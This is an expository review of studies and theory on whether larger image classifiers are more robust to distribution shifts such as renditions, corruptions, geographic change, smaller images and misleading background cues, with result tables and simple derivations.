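ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O both consist of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so gains on them may not carry over to other kinds of distribution shift. If size improves robustness in general, larger networks should also do better on test sets that nobody filtered against a model. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) tested whether larger networks are more robust, along with three other hypotheses, that attention modules, data augmentation and pre-training each improve robustness.

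### Renditions, corruptions and blur

Three of their tests use ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities to ordinary validation images. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-C is scored by mean corruption error, which is a network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Lower scores are better in every column below.

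| Network | Ordinary error, same 200 classes as ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Mean corruption error | Real Blurry Images error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 6.2 | 57.5 | 66.7 | |
| ResNet-50 + attention module (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50 + ImageNet-21K pre-training | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 |
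| ResNet-50 + AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 + DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 |

ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 on all three tests, so size also helps beyond filtered photographs. On renditions, accuracy rises from 36.1% with ResNet-50 to 41.3% with ResNet-152. That is a larger gain in percentage points than on ImageNet-A, but a much smaller relative gain than the near-tripling there.

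Better ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain from size on renditions. A ResNet-101 has an ordinary error of 7.1% on these classes and an ImageNet-R error of 60.7%. The ResNet-50s with CBAM or extra pre-training do about as well on ordinary pictures, but their error on renditions is 2.1 to 2.5 points higher, well above the sampling error of about 0.3 points for 30,000 pictures. AugMix gives a ResNet-50 the same ordinary error as the ResNet-101 and a lower error on renditions, so size is not the only way to get this extra benefit.

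*The Many Faces of Robustness* also tests much deeper networks on corruptions. ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ResNet-500, trained with a different codebase, had mean corruption errors of 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5. Each step roughly triples the depth. The error fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 5.5 in the second, so adding layers still helped up to 500, with slightly smaller gains.

The training setup matters here too. The ResNet-50 in this series scores 3.9 points worse than the one in the table, which is more than half the gain from the first tripling of depth. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's score by 23.1 points, nearly twice the reduction from the whole tenfold increase in depth. The same combination lowers the score of a larger network, ResNeXt-101 (32×8d), from 66.7 to 44.5.

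### Clothing and shopfronts

The clearest case where size didn't help is DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs with its own 48,000 training images. The training images share one setting for the size of the item, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. Each of eight test sets changes one of these. ResNet-152 raised mean average precision from 77.6 to 80.0 on ordinary test images and from 55.1 to 57.1 across the shifted sets. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues say this doesn't support the size hypothesis, because the gain under shift is no more than would be expected from the gain on ordinary images.

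Nearly half of that gain comes from one test set, clothes that nobody is wearing, where the score rises by 7.2 points. The score rises by only 0.6 points for small items and 0.8 for heavily hidden ones. Small objects account for much of ImageNet-A's difficulty, and these results suggest that extra depth does little for them, although recognising clothing is a different task from ImageNet-A's.

A fourth dataset, StreetView StoreFronts, tests how well networks trained on North American shopfronts classify the type of business. A ResNet-50's error rises from 27.2% on familiar locations to 56.7% in France. None of the data augmentations tested helped much. The paper concludes that larger models and augmentation both "helped little for geographic shifts", but its shopfront experiments tested only augmentation, because each copy of the data could be kept for just 30 days. Whether a larger network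 would do better in France is unknown.

### Gradually increasing shifts

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench* by using an image generator to apply 14 kinds of changes, including snow, fog and cartoon style, to pictures in gradual steps. The benchmark has 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. They used an automatic filter to remove pictures that no longer showed their class, and estimated from a user study that about 1% of the remaining pictures still had this problem.

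The main score, relative corruption error, compares how much a network's error rises with how much AlexNet's rises. If $E_s$ is the error at severity $s$ and $E_0$ the error without the change, the score for each kind of change is

$$\frac{\sum_s (E_s - E_0)}{\sum_s (E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_0^{\text{AlexNet}})}$$

and the benchmark averages it over all 14. The next table compares five ResNets with five sizes of DeiT3, a later version of the DeiT transformer.

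| Network | Accuracy without the change (%) | Accuracy at the strongest setting (%) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90 | 72 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-34 | 91 | 75 | 0.843 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 72 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 73 | 0.842 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 73 | 0.790 |
| DeiT3-Small | 92 | 77 | 0.747 |
| DeiT3-Medium | 92 | 78 | 0.758 |
| DeiT3-Base | 91 | 79 | 0.610 |
| DeiT3-Large | 91 | 80 | 0.574 |
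| DeiT3-Huge | 92 | 81 | 0.582 |

In both families, relative corruption error tends to fall as the networks grow. But ResNet-152, which has the lowest error of the ResNets on this measure, is less accurate than ResNet-34 at both ends of the scale. Its accuracy falls less partly because it starts lower. Anyone who needs correct answers on snowy or cartoon-like pictures would choose ResNet-34.

Dünkel and colleagues say in their main text that larger models are more robust partly because they have higher ordinary accuracy. Their supplement makes the stronger claim that ordinary accuracy explains the improvement and the number of parameters does not. This claim is based on the DeiT3 family, where size and shifted accuracy have a partial correlation of −0.358 after controlling for ordinary accuracy.

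The weaker claim is easier to defend, since the DeiT3 family has only five models and the results in the table contradict the stronger claim. DeiT3-Large is one point less accurate than DeiT3-Small on the unchanged pictures but three points more accurate at the strongest setting, so accuracy on the unchanged pictures can't explain its advantage there.

### Smaller pictures

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested how much reduction in image scale 20 ImageNet classifiers tolerate. The networks come from seven families and have 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. Each network has a characteristic scale $S_c$, the smallest relative image size at which it keeps a fixed fraction of its full-size accuracy. A lower $S_c$ means more tolerance. The paper doesn't give the fraction, so the values are more useful for comparing networks than on their own.

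More accurate networks tolerated smaller pictures. With $A$ for full-size accuracy, the fitted line is

$$S_c = 1.639 - 1.282A$$

so a network with 70% accuracy needs pictures at about 74% of full size, and one with 80% accuracy needs about 61%. The next table shows how much of the variation in $S_c$ each set of predictors explains.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (logarithm) | 37.3% |
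| Full-size accuracy | 79.2% |
| Full-size accuracy and number of parameters | 79.3% |
| Full-size accuracy and architecture family | 85.9% |

Parameter count looks like a useful predictor on its own but adds almost nothing once accuracy is known. Adding architecture family improves the fit, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.55), since adding seven families to a fit of only 20 networks would improve it somewhat by chance.

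Kirupakaran concludes that tolerance of small pictures depends more on recognition ability than on network size. But the analysis can't show that making a network larger is useless, because it holds accuracy fixed. If extra parameters make a network more accurate, and greater accuracy comes with more tolerance, the analysis would miss that benefit of size. The result does count against a benefit of size beyond accuracy, at least across families.

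The ResNets show a hint of an effect of depth beyond that of accuracy. ResNet-152's characteristic scale, $S_c$, is 0.038 below the fitted line, while those of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are 0.022 and 0.031 above it. By the paper's definition, a higher $S_c$ means less tolerance, so the deepest ResNet did better than its accuracy predicts. The paper contradicts this definition when it describes networks above the line as more tolerant than expected. Over all 20 networks, distance from the line has almost no correlation with parameter count (−0.046).

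### Misleading cues and minority groups

Increasing network size has had its worst results on datasets where something other than the object usually predicts the label. Waterbirds places birds on backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The relevant score is accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds over land.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch on three such datasets, with 16 combinations of training settings for each size. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with an unfamiliar hospital. On FMoW, which tests models on satellite images from later years and scores them on their worst region, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

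These tests were meant to rule out size as the reason for another method's success. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like, then picks the class under which a new picture is most probable. The one in this study had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in ResNet-50. It reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, while an ordinarily trained classifier reached 32.2%. Accuracy stayed flat for larger ResNets, which suggests that the training objective made the difference. But on the snow and cartoon pictures of *CNS-Bench*, a generative classifier lost more accuracy than two ordinary transformers did.

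Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing a model's size can hurt its performance. An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people are men. To protect the small groups, they gave each group equal total weight in training.

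The CelebA experiments varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in testing, while the widest ones fitted every training picture but misclassified more than 60% of that group. The Waterbirds experiments put a layer of random features on top of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18 and varied the number of features. The best model had 90 features and a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error, the usual measure, fell with size on both datasets, so it would not have revealed the larger models' higher error on the worst group.

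The harm depends on the equal weighting. Without it, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group errors at every size. This fits the flat results for larger ResNets, which were trained without the weighting and so had no benefit from it to lose.

In simulations, the effect appeared when 90% of examples were in the majority groups and the cue was much clearer than the object. Worst-group error was 28.5% at best and rose to about 55% for very large models. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the cue, the large models did best. Discarding majority examples to balance the groups also helped, and a large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

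### Larger pre-trained models

Results for pre-trained models are more favourable to size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, most of them trained on far more than ImageNet-1K. The six kinds of test included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The failure rate is the share of originally correct pictures that a model gets wrong after the change, with an approximation where no original exists. With $D$ for the number of training images and $P$ for the number of parameters, the fitted failure rate in percent is

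$$137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} P$$

Ten times as many parameters is therefore associated with a failure rate 12.5 points lower, and ten times as many images with a rate only half a point lower. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, extra data helped more than extra width. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Instagram comparison on ImageNet-A kept the network's design fixed, while these 36 models differ in design, training method and quality of data. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59), which makes the effects of size and data hard to separate.

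The four DINOv2 transformers give cleaner evidence. All were trained on the same 142 million unlabeled images, and their failure rates fell as model size increased from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, reaching 10.3% for the largest.

These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Zimmerli and colleagues average over all pictures, and none of their six tests isolates a group for which a familiar cue is misleading. Average error also fell with size on CelebA and Waterbirds.

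The models were also trained differently. A network trained from scratch on CelebA learns about hair only from pictures in which gender is a strong clue. Pre-training on varied pictures could supply a clearer signal about the object, and in the simulations large models did well when the object was clear enough relative to the cue. Pre-training isn't always sufficient, since the Waterbirds models used pre-trained features and still got worse as they grew. But only their random layer grew, so the extra parameters couldn't improve the features the model used to recognize birds. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on CelebA, it did better than one trained from scratch but was still much less robust than their generative classifier. That experiment didn't vary size, so it doesn't show whether a larger pre-trained network protects minority groups.

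### Why extra parameters can reduce error under shift

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that size helps in a simplified setting. Covariate shift means the distribution of inputs changes but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Here, training inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and test inputs follow one with a different covariance $\Sigma^*$. The label is the same linear function of the input in both, with noise added in training.

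The model is a network with one hidden layer of $n_1$ units. The hidden weights are random and never change, and training sets only the output weights. Predictions depend on how similar two inputs look to the hidden layer, which is an average over its units:

$$K(x_1,x_2) = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{k=1}^{n_1} \sigma(w_k\cdot x_1)\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x_2)$$

Here $w_k$ holds the random weights of unit $k$, scaled for the number of inputs, and $\sigma$ is the unit's activation function. The variance of this average is proportional to $1/n_1$, so a wider layer makes the predictions depend less on which random weights were drawn.

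A simplified calculation shows why this carries over to shifted data. Split the input into independent directions and let $u_i$ be the model's error in the coefficient for direction $i$. If these errors are uncorrelated, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{ordinary error} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^2], \qquad \text{shifted error} = \sum_i r_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training inputs in direction $i$ and $r_i$ that of the test inputs. Suppose there are two directions with training variances of 4 and 0.25, and the shift swaps them. A model that has seen little variation in the second direction will know its coefficient less well, so let the squared errors be 0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary error is 0.5 and the shifted error about 1.63. If a wider layer halves both squared errors, the ordinary error falls by 0.25 and the shifted error by 0.81.

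The larger model gains more under shift, but the ratio between the two errors stays the same. The surveys of trained networks showed a similar pattern, in which larger models moved along a line without rising above it. Tripuraneni and colleagues derive an exact linear relation between ordinary and shifted error for models with different numbers of excess parameters, in the limit of no regularisation. They also report that adding excess parameters doesn't increase error. The linear relation doesn't hold for models too small to fit their training data. A shift that changes the overall scale of the inputs can make part of the error rise with model size.

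The theory doesn't match real image classifiers, because photographs are not normally distributed, their labels are not linear functions of pixels, and real networks learn all their layers. It also covers width but not depth. Like the proof by Miller and colleagues, it assumes that nobody chose the shift by looking at a model's mistakes, but ImageNet-A was made that way. ImageNet-A is a covariate shift in the sense that people would label a dragonfly beside a yellow shovel by the same rule as any other dragonfly. But the features that networks learned to associate with dragonflies and bananas now indicate the wrong class, and the theory doesn't represent this.

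### How extra parameters can entrench a misleading cue

The explanation from Sagawa and colleagues is that a large model will rely on a cue if doing so leaves it fewer training examples to memorise. A simplified version with squared error shows how this undoes the equal weighting. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A cue agrees with the label except in a minority share $p$ of the pictures. The object gives a noisy measurement, $y$ plus noise with variance $v$. The best prediction from each alone leaves an average squared error of

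$$4p(1-p)\;\text{ using the cue}, \qquad \frac{v}{1+v}\;\text{ using the object}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $v = 2$, using the cue leaves an error of 0.36 and using the object leaves 0.67. Equal weighting makes the minority count as half the data, so $p$ is in effect 0.5 and the cue leaves an error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. A small model trained this way relies on the object.

A large model can memorise whatever the cue or the object fails to explain. Its training error is then zero however the pictures are weighted, so the weighting no longer favours the object. Of the many solutions that fit perfectly, training tends to find one with small weights. If the weight needed to correct a picture is proportional to the square of the correction, the solution with the smallest weights is the one that leaves the least squared error to memorise over the original, unbalanced pictures,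 which favours the cue. When both features are used, the large model gives the cue a weight of 0.68 and the object 0.15, while the small model gives them 0 and 0.33. On a new minority picture, the cue usually outweighs the object in the large model and produces the wrong answer.

The theory of covariate shift leads to a different conclusion because the rule that assigns labels to inputs never changes in that theory. Here the cue helps on most training pictures but misleads on the minority, so estimating its usual relation to the label more precisely doesn't help on the minority pictures.

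Some of ImageNet-A fits this mechanism, since a nail photographed away from its usual wooden background resembles a minority example. But ordinary ImageNet training doesn't balance nails on wood against nails elsewhere, so it encourages even a small network to rely on the wood, and there is no protection for extra size to remove. ImageNet networks also may not be large enough to memorise every exception. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises with size, and in the cropping experiment the benefit of depth remained after the backgrounds were cropped out, so any harm of this kind must be smaller than the gains from recognising objects better.

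Neither theory applies to ImageNet-O. Its photographs have no correct label, so a wider network has no fixed label rule to estimate, and the object doesn't indicate a correct class. A familiar background might still make a network confident about an unfamiliar object, but both theories concern errors in predicting a label, not whether a larger network would be less confident on such pictures than on familiar ones.
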